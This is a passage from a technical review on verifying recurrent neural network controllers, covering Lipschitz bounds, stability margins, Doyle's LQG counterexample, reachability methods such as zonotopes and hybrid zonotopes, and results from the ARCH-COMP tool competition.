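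**A stable loop can still be unsafe.** In setting A, a loop that starts at x = 1 with an empty memory reaches x = 1.2 before the deviation shrinks. If the safety limit is 1.1, the loop violates it at the first step. In the robot study, the objective penalises robots that come within 0.185 m of each other, and a collision occurs below 0.165 m. The theorem guarantees convergence but not a minimum distance, so the absence of collisions is established only for the simulated runs. Revay and colleagues also trained a Youla controller with the limit |u| ≤ 5. It learned to react strongly to small disturbances and cautiously to large ones, which a linear controller cannot do. Stability held for every input, but training enforced the limit only on the disturbances it sampled.

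**The certified controller is good enough to use.** The aircraft data show that a tight bound can nearly double a model's error. A controller with a gain of 0.054 can respond to a lasting error of one metre with a sustained speed of only about 5 cm per second. Zakwan and colleagues report no appreciable loss from this limit, but they did not compare it with a looser one. The cart-pole study better addresses the concern about performance. There, the choice of signal mattered more than the bound, and only the network that received surprises instead of raw measurements could react strongly and remain certified.

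## Robustness to disturbances, plant changes and delay

The gain bounds in the last section limit how strongly a network reacts to its input. Researchers often call such a network robust, but they also use the word for a loop that tolerates changes in the plant and for one that recovers quickly from a sudden disturbance. A controller can do well on one of these properties and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

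| Property | Measure | Value in setting C |
|---|---|---|
| Small reaction to input errors | Lipschitz constant over a sequence | 0.54 over one step, 0.23 over a long run |
| Tolerance of plant changes and delay | gain margin and delay margin | a factor of 2.75; 2.7 time steps |
| Fast return after a shock | recovery time | about 21 steps to shrink a deviation a hundredfold |

The Lipschitz constant in this table describes the controller on its own. The margins and the recovery time describe the closed loop.

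### The Lipschitz constant over a sequence

Take two runs, a and b, of a network with memory. Its Lipschitz constant over N steps is the smallest number L such that

‖o_a(N) − o_b(N)‖ ≤ L·‖(v_a, h_a(0)) − (v_b, h_b(0))‖

always holds. The right-hand side stacks all N inputs and the starting memory into one long vector, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

In setting C the controller is h⁺ = tanh(0.5·h + 0.2·x). A change in the newest measurement reaches the output with a weight of at most 0.2, a change one step older with 0.1, and so on. A change in the starting memory has a weight of at most 0.5ᴺ. Together these give

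L = √(0.25ᴺ + 0.04·(1 + 0.25 + … + 0.25ᴺ⁻¹))

which is 0.54 for one step, 0.34 for two and 0.26 for three, and then levels off at 0.23. The constant is largest for short sequences because an error in the starting memory has not yet faded. An analysis that assumes a correct starting memory would give 0.20 for one step, less than half the true value.

For the controller in setting B, with w = 1.1, the weight of the starting memory after N steps is 1.1ᴺ near the resting state at zero. This weight reaches 6.7 after 20 steps and keeps growing, so no constant bounds it for all sequence lengths.

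### Carrying bounds back through time

The exact constant is infeasible to compute for larger networks. The first methods with guarantees only bounded how far the output could move if each input in one particular sequence shifted by up to ε.

The simplest approach computes a range for every unit, step by step, but does not account for the fact that two units may depend on the same input. Suppose a measurement x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, two units store tanh(x) and tanh(0.8·x), and the output is their difference. The separate ranges allow an output of up to 0.84, although the true maximum is 0.08 because the two units rise and fall together.

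*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of this loss by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. In the example, tanh(x) stays within 0.014 of 0.924·x, and tanh(0.8·x) stays within 0.008 of 0.760·x. Their difference therefore stays within 0.022 of 0.164·x and can't exceed 0.104.

For a recurrent network, the method starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each activation with its upper bounding line where the weight is positive and its lower bounding line where the weight is negative, substitutes the expression for the activation's input, and repeats this for the previous time step. The resulting bound is a linear function of the input sequence and the initial state, and its maximum has a simple formula. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the network's answer provably stays the same. In an LSTM, the gates multiply other signals,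 so the bounding lines become planes over two variables, and finding each plane requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

Certifying 1,000 samples on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for LSTMs that read 4 inputs in sequence and a day for those that read 14. A controller that updates a hundred times per second reads 14 inputs in 0.14 seconds. The certified ε also generally shrank as sequences grew longer.

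Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the planes faster. They sample points on the curved surface and use linear programming to fit the closest plane below the samples. They then lower the plane by the largest amount it rises above the surface, so that it is valid between the samples too. They also found that the tightest plane for each product does not always give the tightest bound on the output. In their worked example, a single LSTM cell has two outputs, and the proof must show that the second is always larger. With the tightest planes, the lower bound on the second output minus the first is −0.11, so the proof fails. It succeeds when they blend several valid planes for each product, using gradient descent to find a blend that raises this bound. With this method they certified speech, image and motion-sensor classifiers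 that earlier tools could not handle.

A verifier can also tighten such bounds by splitting a unit's range into pieces and bounding each piece separately. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for a broad class of activation functions.

These certificates apply only near the input sequence they were computed for, and they assume that the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In a closed loop, a different output alters the plant's state, which changes later inputs. A proof about the loop must therefore include the plant's equations, as reachability analysis does.

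### Lipschitz bounds by convex relaxation

A Lipschitz constant covers all input sequences at once. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on it for plain recurrent networks. They unroll the network over N steps, which turns it into a feedforward network with one layer per step. For each tanh they keep only the slope restriction

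Δs·(Δv − Δs) ≥ 0

where Δv and Δs are now the differences between two runs. Each restriction enters with a multiplier, as in the S-procedure, and a solver looks for the smallest ρ = L² that satisfies the resulting LMI.

For setting C's controller over one step, Δv = 0.5·Δh + 0.2·Δx and the output is s itself. With a multiplier of 2, the condition is

2·Δs·Δv − Δs² ≤ ρ·(Δh² + Δx²)

The left-hand side is largest at Δs = Δv, where it equals Δv², so the condition reduces to

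(0.5·Δh + 0.2·Δx)² ≤ ρ·(Δh² + Δx²)

The smallest ρ is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so L = 0.54 and the bound is exact.

They tested the method on 100 networks trained to predict the levels in three connected tanks, with sequences of 1 to 100 steps. A gradient-ascent search like the one in the REN study gave a lower bound on the true constant. On average, the certified upper bound was less than 1% above this lower bound for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. The true constant lies between the two, so the certified bound overestimates it by at most about 30% on average. As with the one-unit controller, the constant was largest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps. This matters for predictive control, which often restarts its model from a new estimate of the memory and so stays in the sensitive early phase.

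Random testing underestimated the constants, giving values well below those from gradient ascent even with ten million random pairs per estimate. The gap widened with sequence length because the worst input sequences make up a smaller share of all sequences as length increases. Restricting the inputs to their normal operating range lowered the certified bound by only 1.1% on average.

They measure only the last output and repeat the calculation for every sequence length, a detail of their definition that is easy to get wrong. Suppose two runs differ by 4 in the first input and 3 in the second, and their outputs differ by 5 and then 0. Comparing the whole sequences gives a ratio of 5/√(4² + 3²) = 1. But the second input came too late to affect the first output, so the network amplified a difference of 4 into 5, a ratio of 1.25.

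The good results come from networks that were easy cases. Training pushed the norm of every recurrent matrix below 1, so the effect of earlier states fades quickly in all of them. The paper does not report the number of hidden units, so it gives little evidence of how the method scales. It also does not cover LSTMs or GRUs.

### How long a shock lasts

A Lipschitz constant limits the size of an error but not its duration. Yoshihara and colleagues address duration with the recovery time described earlier. For a single-layer LSTM and a tolerance e, their guaranteed limit is the time after which

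μ·ρᵗ·D·‖U_y‖ ≤ e

holds for good. Here ρ is the spectral radius from the δISS test, D is the diameter of the invariant set, U_y holds the output weights, and μ is a correction factor that depends on the matrix in the test. The formula assumes that the disturbance threw the memory from one end of the invariant set to the other. With ρ = 0.95, D·‖U_y‖ = 10, e = 0.01 and μ ignored, the limit is 135 steps. If a glitch really displaced the output by only 0.1, recovery would take 45.

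Their two-tank study compares the guarantee with measurements. LSTMs with 22 cells predicted both water levels. A false offset of 1, 5 or 9 disturbed both level readings, which were on a scale from 0 to 10, for about ten steps. Training for some of the networks had included random pulses.

| Network | Recovery after offset 1 | Largest error | Recovery after offset 9 | Largest error | Guaranteed recovery |
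|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.3 | 0.03 | 24.4 | 1.23 | none |
| Trained with pulses up to 1 | 17.0 | 0.06 | 17.3 | 0.82 | none |
| Trained with pulses up to 10 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 5.88 | none |
| Trained with the δISS penalty | 0.9 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 2.80 | 19.3 |

The times are in the study's own units. The network with the guarantee recovered more than twenty times as fast as the ordinary one, but its largest error was seven times as big after the small offset and more than twice as big after the large one. This may be because a network that forgets quickly has to rely on its current reading, so a false reading affects it more. Which network is more robust then depends on whether the plant is harmed more by a short, large error or a long, small one.

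The guarantee is loose, since its limit of 19.3 is about twenty times the measured recovery. It is still useful because it covers every disturbance within the input range, and the networks trained on pulses have no such limit. Like the other results so far, it applies only to the network, and the loop's recovery also depends on the plant.

### The margins of setting C

To find the margins of setting C, replace tanh(v) by v, which is accurate for small deviations. Let the actuator be k times as strong as the designer assumed:

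x⁺ = 0.9·x − k·h,  h⁺ = 0.5·h + 0.2·x

The eigenvalues λ satisfy λ² − 1.4·λ + 0.45 + 0.2·k = 0, and both lie inside the unit circle for k between −0.25 and 2.75, so the gain margin is 2.75. The unstable variant with b = 0.8 in the section on closed loops has the same eigenvalues as this loop with k = 4, well above the margin.

For the delay margin, follow an oscillation once around the loop. Plant and controller together multiply it by

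0.2 / ((z − 0.5)·(z − 0.9))

and the minus sign in the plant turns it over. The oscillation sustains itself if it returns with the same size and in phase. The size stays the same at 0.363 radians per step, or one cycle in about 17 steps. At that frequency the signal is still 0.985 radians (56°) away from being in phase. Each extra step of delay uses up another 0.363 radians, so the loop can afford 0.985/0.363 ≈ 2.7 steps.

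| Extra delay | Spectral radius | Steps to shrink a deviation a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.806 | 21 |
| 1 step | 0.917 | 53 |
| 2 steps | 0.976 | 187 |
| 3 steps | 1.007 | never |

With two extra steps of delay, the loop is stable but takes nine times as long to recover, so a delay can severely degrade performance well before it makes the loop unstable. Such delays are realistic, since the LSTM-based predictive controller that needed 0.20 seconds per decision, with 0.10 available, would add at least one step.

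Each margin also holds only when everything else is exact. If the actuator is 50% too strong, which is well within the gain margin, the delay margin falls from 2.7 steps to 1.2, so the loop no longer tolerates two extra steps of delay.

The plant's own growth factor a can change too. With k = 1 and no extra delay, small deviations decay for every a from 0.9 to just below 1.4. For large deviations the limit is lower because the action saturates, as in setting A. Once a is above 1, no action is strong enough beyond x = 1/(a − 1), and the boundary of the region of attraction passes through two further resting states:

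| a | Small deviations | Resting states away from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | decay | none |
| 1.1 | decay | x ≈ ±9.9 |
| 1.2 | decay | x ≈ ±4.3 |
| 1.3 | decay | x ≈ ±2.1 |
| 1.39 | decay | x ≈ ±0.5 |
| above 1.4 | grow | none |

For a below 1, the circle criterion still proves that the loop is stable from every starting state. At a = 1.39, the loop is stable according to a linear analysis, but a deviation of only about 0.5 can be too large for it to correct.

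Saturation limits disturbance rejection in the same way, even with a = 0.9. A constant push of 0.1 moves the plant by 0.2, compared with 1 without the controller. If the response scaled proportionally, a push of 2 would move the plant by 4. It actually moves it by about 10, because the controller can cancel at most 1 unit of the push.

### Plants known only within intervals

Margins cover only one change at a time. If an engineer knows that a lies within an interval, a single Lyapunov function can prove stability for the whole interval. The function V = x² − 1.4·x·h + 3.5·h² proved stability for setting C with a = 0.9. The next value of V contains the term (a·x − h)², so it is convex in a and is largest at one end of the interval. It is therefore enough to check the LMI at the two ends. With τ = 3, as in that proof, the LMI holds at a = 0.35 and at a = 0.92, so V proves stability for every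 a in between, even if a changes from step to step. The interval does not reach 1.0 because this V was chosen for a = 0.9 only.

Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, apply this idea to linear plants with memoryless neural controllers. The number of corners doubles with each uncertain entry, so they derive a more conservative condition that avoids checking corners. On a chain of three carts joined by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping known to within 5%, this condition took 0.17 seconds to check, compared with 673 seconds for the corners, and the certified region was only 0.7% smaller. With four carts it took 0.32 seconds, and the corner check did not finish in three hours. On an inverted pendulum with a 64-neuron controller, the certified region shrank as the uncertainty in the pendulum's length grew.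 Zhang and Xu say that the method extends to recurrent controllers but do not test this. The one-unit example suggests that adding the controller's memory to the state in V would work, though it makes the LMI larger.

Unlike intervals for the entries, IQCs can describe an unknown delay or a vibration that the model leaves out, as they did the pendulum's remainder in the section on closed loops. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) uses them to bound the worst-case gap between the neural loop and a reference loop that already performs robustly. This suits engineers who have a trusted classical design, since the neural loop's behaviour differs from that design's by no more than the bound.

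### Optimal controllers without margins

A linear controller that performs excellently on the model can still have poor margins. John Doyle showed this in 1978 in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, whose abstract reads "There are none." An LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controller minimises the average of a quadratic cost under random disturbances and sensor noise. It has a memory because it feeds back an estimate of the plant's state.

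Doyle's plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u

with a sensor that measures only x₁. The factor m is the true strength of the actuator, and the design assumes m = 1. The cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and a random disturbance of intensity σ pushes both states equally. For q = σ = 60 the optimal gains of the controller and of its estimator are both 10. Two of the coefficients in the loop's characteristic polynomial are then

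1 + 100·(1 − m)  and  16 + 200·(m − 1)

and stability requires both to be positive. An actuator 2% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable, and so does one 9% weaker. Raising q and σ shrinks the tolerance further, without limit.

If the sensor measured both states, the same feedback gains would stabilise the plant for every m above 0.2. The fragility therefore comes from the interaction between the feedback and the memory that reconstructs the missing state.

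Like the LQG controller in Doyle's example, a recurrent controller trained on a simulated plant minimises an average cost and reconstructs what it can't measure. The example shows that a low cost is no evidence of large stability margins, though it doesn't show that the recurrent controller's margins are small. The designer has to design for large margins explicitly, for instance by varying the plant during training, as the RAPTOR team did with its 1,000 simulated quadrotors. A simple test of the margins is to scale the controller's action and add delay in simulation until the loop fails. This gives only an upper limit, since the loop might fail sooner from other starting states.

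### Does a small Lipschitz constant make a controller robust?

Hamelbeck and Schiffer describe the Lipschitz constant as a widely used robustness metric in control. It limits how much sensor noise reaches the actuator, but a low constant does not ensure tolerance of plant changes, because some plants need a strong reaction. Without control, the plant x⁺ = 3·x + u triples its deviation at each step. A memoryless controller u = −K·x stabilises it only for K between 2 and 4, so every such controller with a Lipschitz constant below 2 fails.

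Setting C shows the same conflict in a plant that is stable by itself. Changing only b, the weight of the measurement, gives the following limits for small deviations:

| b | Controller's gain | Limit on a | Gain margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 9.5 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.75 | 2.7 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 steps |

Halving b makes the loop much more tolerant of delay but less tolerant of a plant that grows faster. With b = 0.1 and a above 1.2, the controller is too weak to stabilize the plant. With b = 0.4, the limit on a is the same, but above it the controller overcorrects and the loop oscillates. The value of b in the middle row allows the largest a, but no value of b is best for both plant growth and delay.

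The claim is correct in one case, when the plant is stable and the product of the gains is below 1. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for any delay, even if the controller's action has the wrong sign. In setting C the plant's gain is 10, so the controller's gain would have to stay below 0.1. Such a controller would control the plant poorly. A constant push of 0.1 would move the plant by more than 0.5, compared with 0.2 in setting C as it stands.

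## Proving safety over a fixed number of steps

A loop with good margins can still cross a safety limit on its way back to the target. Many tasks, such as a landing, a docking manoeuvre or a batch in a chemical reactor, also end after a known time. For these tasks, it is enough to prove that the loop crosses no safety limit during the T steps the task lasts.

Let S(0) be the set of joint starting states (x, h), D the set of possible disturbances and F the update of the whole loop. The reachable sets are

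S(k+1) = { F(x, h, d) : (x, h) in S(k), d in D }

and the bounded safety question is whether any of S(0), …, S(T) contains an unsafe state. Simulation can find a violation, but a finite number of runs can't rule one out. As an example, let setting C start with |x| ≤ 0.1 and an empty memory, and ask whether |x| stays below 0.5 for 20 steps. The true deviation never exceeds its starting limit of 0.1, so the loop is safe, and the difficulty lies in proving it.

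### Unrolling the network

Unrolling, which Hamelbeck and Schiffer used to compute Lipschitz bounds, turns T steps of a recurrent network into a feedforward network with T hidden layers. This network takes the whole input sequence at once and gives the same output, so verification tools for feedforward networks apply. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues used this idea in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019) to verify closed loops with recurrent controllers. Their networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

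Each input has to wait until the layer that uses it, and they compare two ways of arranging this. With "Input on Start", the first layer multiplies every input by the input weights, and the later layers carry the products along. With "Input on Demand", the layers carry the raw inputs, and each layer multiplies only the one it uses. For a controller with 2 measurements and 16 hidden units, a waiting input takes up 16 numbers in the first scheme and 2 in the second. (The carried numbers have to bypass the ReLU, which would erase the negative ones.)

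The next step is to write the whole loop as constraints. A ReLU y = max(0, v), with v between −M and M, is equivalent to

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ M·δ,  y ≤ v + M·(1 − δ),  δ = 0 or 1

where the binary variable δ records whether the unit is active. Akintunde and colleagues add linear constraints for the starting states, the measurements and the plant, and finally the opposite of the property they want to prove. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear constraints on variables of which some must be whole numbers, then looks for a solution.

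Any solution to the constraints gives every state and action in a run of the loop that violates the property, and every violating run is a solution. If no solution exists, the property therefore holds. The method is complete, meaning that given enough time, it always determines correctly whether the property holds.

This completeness holds for a loop that starts with an empty memory and whose plant can be described exactly by linear constraints. The test plant, a pendulum that the controller should keep upright, cannot be described this way, so the team replaced it with a ReLU network. The answers are exact for that network, but the proof does not cover any difference between it and the real pendulum.

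The controller had 16 hidden units and could only push left or right with a force of 1. The pendulum started up to π/64 to the right of vertical, possibly moving further right. The property was that after exactly n steps it is no more than ε to the left. A proof for the whole period would need this check for every n up to T. For the loosest limit, ε = π/10, the results were:

| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Time, Input on Start | Time, Input on Demand |
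|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.06 s | 0.004 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 s | 14 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54 s | 32 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

The sudden drop in the last column probably occurs because the property fails at eight steps. The search can stop once it finds one violating run, whereas a proof has to rule out every combination of active and inactive units. Across all four values of ε, Input on Demand was faster in every case with four or more steps, but slightly slower in five of the eight cases with two or three steps.

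The solver also found a design error. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, it returned a run that starts upright and at rest, in which the controller pushes left three times without correcting the fall. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the controller after such a result and verifying it again.

The number of variables in both schemes grows with the cube of the number of steps. One reason is that the encoding contains a separate unrolled network for every action, so the network for the eighth action recomputes the hidden states already in the network for the seventh. An encoding that shared hidden states between steps would grow only linearly, but it would still need the binary variables. For 16 units over 8 steps, there are 128 of these, with about 3·10³⁸ possible combinations. Solvers discard most combinations in large groups, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number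 of steps. For a controller that updates a hundred times per second, a proof over eight steps covers 0.08 seconds of operation.

### How over-approximation accumulates

The usual alternative is to compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. If the over-approximation does contain unsafe states, the check is inconclusive, because the loop may be unable to reach any of them.

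The simplest over-approximation is a box, with a separate range for each variable. Suppose |x| ≤ X and |h| ≤ H in setting C. Then the limits after one step are

X⁺ = 0.9·X + H,  H⁺ = tanh(0.5·H + 0.2·X)

While X and H are small, each step multiplies the pair (X, H) by the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0.2, 0.5). The eigenvalues of this matrix are (1.4 ± √0.96)/2, or 1.19 and 0.21. The box therefore soon grows by 19% per step, even though true deviations shrink by about 19% per step on average.

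| Step | Largest deviation by boxes | True largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 1.54 | 0.002 |

The boxes prove that the loop stays below 0.5 for 11 steps, but they don't prove it for step 12 or later. The growth slows once the tanh saturates, and X levels off at about 9.86, barely below the limit of 10 that follows from |h| ≤ 1 without analyzing the controller.

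Like the small-gain test, a box ignores the sign of the controller's action. It includes every combination of x and h within its bounds, even a large positive x with a large negative h, so the sizes of their contributions add. The box therefore grows exactly as fast as the unstable loop whose controller pushes in the wrong direction.

One remedy is to split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. Halving the range of x halves the width of each box, which offsets four steps of growth. If the loop also has 20 hidden units that can each start anywhere within a range, halving every range produces at least a million pieces and still offsets only about four steps of growth.

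Another remedy is to compute boxes less often. Over two steps, small deviations in setting C follow x(k+2) = 0.61·x(k) − 1.4·h(k), where the opposing contributions of x have already cancelled in the factor 0.61 = 0.81 − 0.20. If we compute a new box only every second step, the growth falls to 1.6% per two steps. If we compute one only every third step, the box shrinks by 15% each time, and the proof succeeds for any number of steps as long as the deviations are small. Bounding several steps jointly is more accurate but produces larger expressions, and bounding all of them jointly requires analysing the fully unrolled network.

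### Sets that keep dependencies

Better set representations avoid this choice by recording how the variables depend on each other. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + g₁·ξ₁ + g₂·ξ₂ + … + g_m·ξ_m

where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each factor ξ can take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, x starts as 0.1·ξ₁. After one step x = 0.09·ξ₁ and h ≈ 0.02·ξ₁. Both depend on the same factor, so after the second step x = 0.081·ξ₁ − 0.02·ξ₁ = 0.061·ξ₁, compared with a limit of 0.101 from the boxes.

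Because tanh is not linear, the method replaces it with a line and adds a new factor for the error. For inputs between −1 and 1, tanh(v) stays within 0.055 of 0.816·v. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the best line has an error of only 0.009. The example starts with small deviations, so the error stays below 0.00001 at every step, and the zonotope limit at step 18 agrees with the true value of 0.002. Larger deviations produce larger errors, which add uncertainty to the next step. Each unit also adds a generator at every step. Tools merge small generators to save time, but this enlarges the set further.

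A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it represents the ReLU poorly. If the input v is ξ₁, the output is ξ₁ when ξ₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A star set adds linear constraints on the factors, such as ξ₁ ≥ 0, so it can describe each of the two cases exactly. Each unit whose input can have either sign then splits the set in two, so 20 such units can produce about a million sets. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the star-set method for recurrent networks, and a later version uses sparse star sets to run faster.

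A hybrid zonotope keeps all the cases in one object. Some of its factors can only be −1 or 1, and each of these selects one side of a ReLU's bend. With 20 such factors and some equality constraints, it can describe up to about a million flat-sided pieces. A mixed-integer solver has to search through them only when someone asks a question about the set.

| Set | Description | Dependencies it keeps |
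|---|---|---|
| Box | a separate range for each variable | none |
| Zonotope | centre plus generators with free factors | linear |
| Star set | a zonotope with linear constraints on the factors | linear, for one case of each ReLU |
| Hybrid zonotope | some factors limited to −1 and 1 | linear, for all cases together |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in the starting state plus a range for the error | curved |

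### Forward and backward sets for a recurrent loop

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply hybrid zonotopes to loops in which both plant and controller are recurrent ReLU networks. They compute the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is a starting state and x_t is the state it leads to at time t. The forward reachable set consists of the x_t values in pairs whose x₁ is a starting state of interest, and the backward set consists of the x₁ values in pairs whose x_t is unsafe.

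In setting C with an empty memory, the pairs for two steps are (x, 0.61·x) as long as deviations are small. A start between −0.1 and 0.1 leads to values between −0.061 and 0.061. If the values from 0.03 to 0.05 were unsafe, the dangerous starts would be 0.049 to 0.082. Working backward this way requires knowing the starting memory, because a deviation of 0.05 after two steps can also come from x = 0.31 if the memory starts at 0.10. Zhang and Xu assume that all hidden states start at zero, though they note that the method extends to other starting values.

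The method computes the pairs by carrying the starting set through the network one layer and one time step at a time. Each hidden state depends on the layer below and on its own previous value. The calculation combines these two through the factors they share, so that both always belong to the same starting state. The network therefore doesn't need to be unrolled, and the resulting sets are exact.

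The amount of computation still grows over the steps, because every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three constraints, and these accumulate. The engineer limits this growth by capping the number of binary factors. Any of these ReLUs left without a binary factor is approximated by a triangle around its bent graph. The ReLUs with the largest triangles stay exact. For an input range from α to β, the triangle's area is −α·β/2, so a ReLU with the range −1 to 2 (area 1) takes priority over one with the range −0.1 to 3 (area 0.15). Allowing more binary factors never enlarges the computed sets, and with enough of them the sets are exact.

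Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers. A network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates a predictive controller. Between times 2 and 5, the number of ReLUs that needed a binary factor rose from 3 to 9. The sets were exact with all 9 binary factors and visibly larger with only 2. Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and used the backward set to find the starting states that reach it at time 5 and the sequences of states in between, which is more useful to a designer than learning only that the system could not be certified.

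Zhang and Xu give no run times, so we can't compare their method's speed with that of unrolling. Nine binary factors allow at most 512 cases, which a solver can handle easily, but the example covers only half a second of motion. The sets are exact only for the two networks, and Zhang and Xu give no bound on how far the first network can deviate from the carts. In the equations as printed, that network receives only the control action and starts with an empty memory, so the carts' starting positions can influence it only through the controller's actions.

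Disturbances complicate backward analysis because the same starting state can lead to different next states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the states that must reach a set from those that may reach it. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5·x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, and the set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, every start with |x| ≤ 0.8 must be in the set after one step, and every start with |x| ≤ 1.2 may be. If the set is a goal, the proof has to use the smaller range or an approximation that lies inside it, whereas if the set is dangerous, it has to use the larger range or an approximation that contains it.

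Going backwards through a network is hard because many inputs can give the same output. Akinwande and colleagues therefore combine forward and backward analysis to try to ease the scaling problems each has alone. Their controllers are feedforward. For a controller with memory, the backward sets would have to contain joint states, most of which might never occur in operation.

### Continuous time and learned dynamics

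Plants move between the controller's updates. A deviation that follows sin(πt), for example, is zero at every whole second and reaches 1 in between, so a proof that covers only whole seconds would miss it. For a plant described by a differential equation, a tool has to enclose the entire motion. This enclosure is called a flowpipe.

Taylor models are a common way to build one. For example, suppose dx/dt = −x over 0.1 seconds, with a start x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. A first approximation of the motion is x₀·(1 − t), and we assume its error is at most e. Substituting the approximation and its error into the differential equation and integrating gives a new error of at most 0.0055 + 0.1·e. For e = 0.0062, this is 0.0061, which is within the assumed bound, so the true solution must lie within 0.0062 of the approximation. The actual error is at most about 0.0053. The tool then starts the next 0.1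 seconds from x = 0.9·x₀ ± 0.0062. Because this expression still contains x₀, later steps can cancel contributions as a zonotope does.

For a controller that updates at fixed times, the tool bounds the network's output over the current set at each update, then computes the flowpipe with the action held constant. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, point out that earlier tools often turned the plant's set into a box before passing it to the network. This loses the dependence between state and action at every update, as in the box calculation for setting C. Their tool, DiffReach, bounds the network with CROWN, a method of the same kind as POPQORN. They require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the output is again a linear expression in the starting state plus a range, and no box is needed.

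The same calculation applies if a neural differential equation replaces the plant's equations. The flowpipe then encloses the learned model's runs, but the real plant can leave it. Shen and Chou acknowledge this and suggest adding an estimated model error to the sets. If the neural differential equation is the controller instead, the proof has to cover its solver's discrete update, just as it has to cover the update of any other recurrent network.

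DiffReach runs on graphics processors and handles many starting sets at once. On a randomly initialised model with three layers of 96 units and a horizon of 10 steps, it was about a hundred times faster than plain CROWN, but its sets were slightly larger because plain CROWN bounds all the steps jointly. On a quadrotor, immrax, a tool based on interval calculations, was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of its sets grew to infinite size. The largest test had six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds for a horizon of two seconds, and its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those in 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can only underestimate the true range, so DiffReach's ranges were on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

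These sets also grow over long horizons. For a quadrotor with a trained controller, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times that of the simulated set at the original horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the ratio to 6.2.

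Shen and Chou's calculation is differentiable, so they can also train models to be easier to verify by adding the size of the reachable sets to the training loss. The trained models predicted almost as well as ordinary ones, and their reachable sets were much smaller. In a hardware test that was only a demonstration, a predictive controller used these models to compute reachable sets while planning, and it produced about ten plans per second on a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped object.

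None of these networks has a hidden state. A recurrent controller could be treated the same way by adding its memory to the state, but 20 memory units would increase a quadrotor's state from 12 variables to 32, and the storage DiffReach needs grows with the square of the number of variables.

Two older tools, GoTube and NNV, apply to similar systems. GoTube encloses the runs of neural differential equations, but Shen and Chou note that its guarantee is statistical. The enclosure is correct only with a stated probability, whereas a flowpipe with verified error ranges contains every run of the model. NNV is a set-based tool for networks and the loops they control.

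### The annual tool competition

Developers of such tools compare them each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with shared benchmarks and hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present the results for neural controllers in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools took part. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which factors may also be multiplied together. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

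The 12 benchmarks included an adaptive cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CORA verified 14 of 23 problem instances, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. It verified the quadrotor, with 12 state variables and 50 control steps, in 33 seconds. It verified a pole balanced on a cart only after the team had shrunk each starting range to 40% of its width. The spacecraft problem was still undecided after 95 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", in the words of the report, as the boxes did in setting C.

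The way a controller was trained greatly affected how long the proof took. In a navigation task, two networks of the same size had to steer a robot past an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and had to split the set of starting states repeatedly. It took 2.3 seconds to verify the other network, which had been trained on sets of states instead of single states.

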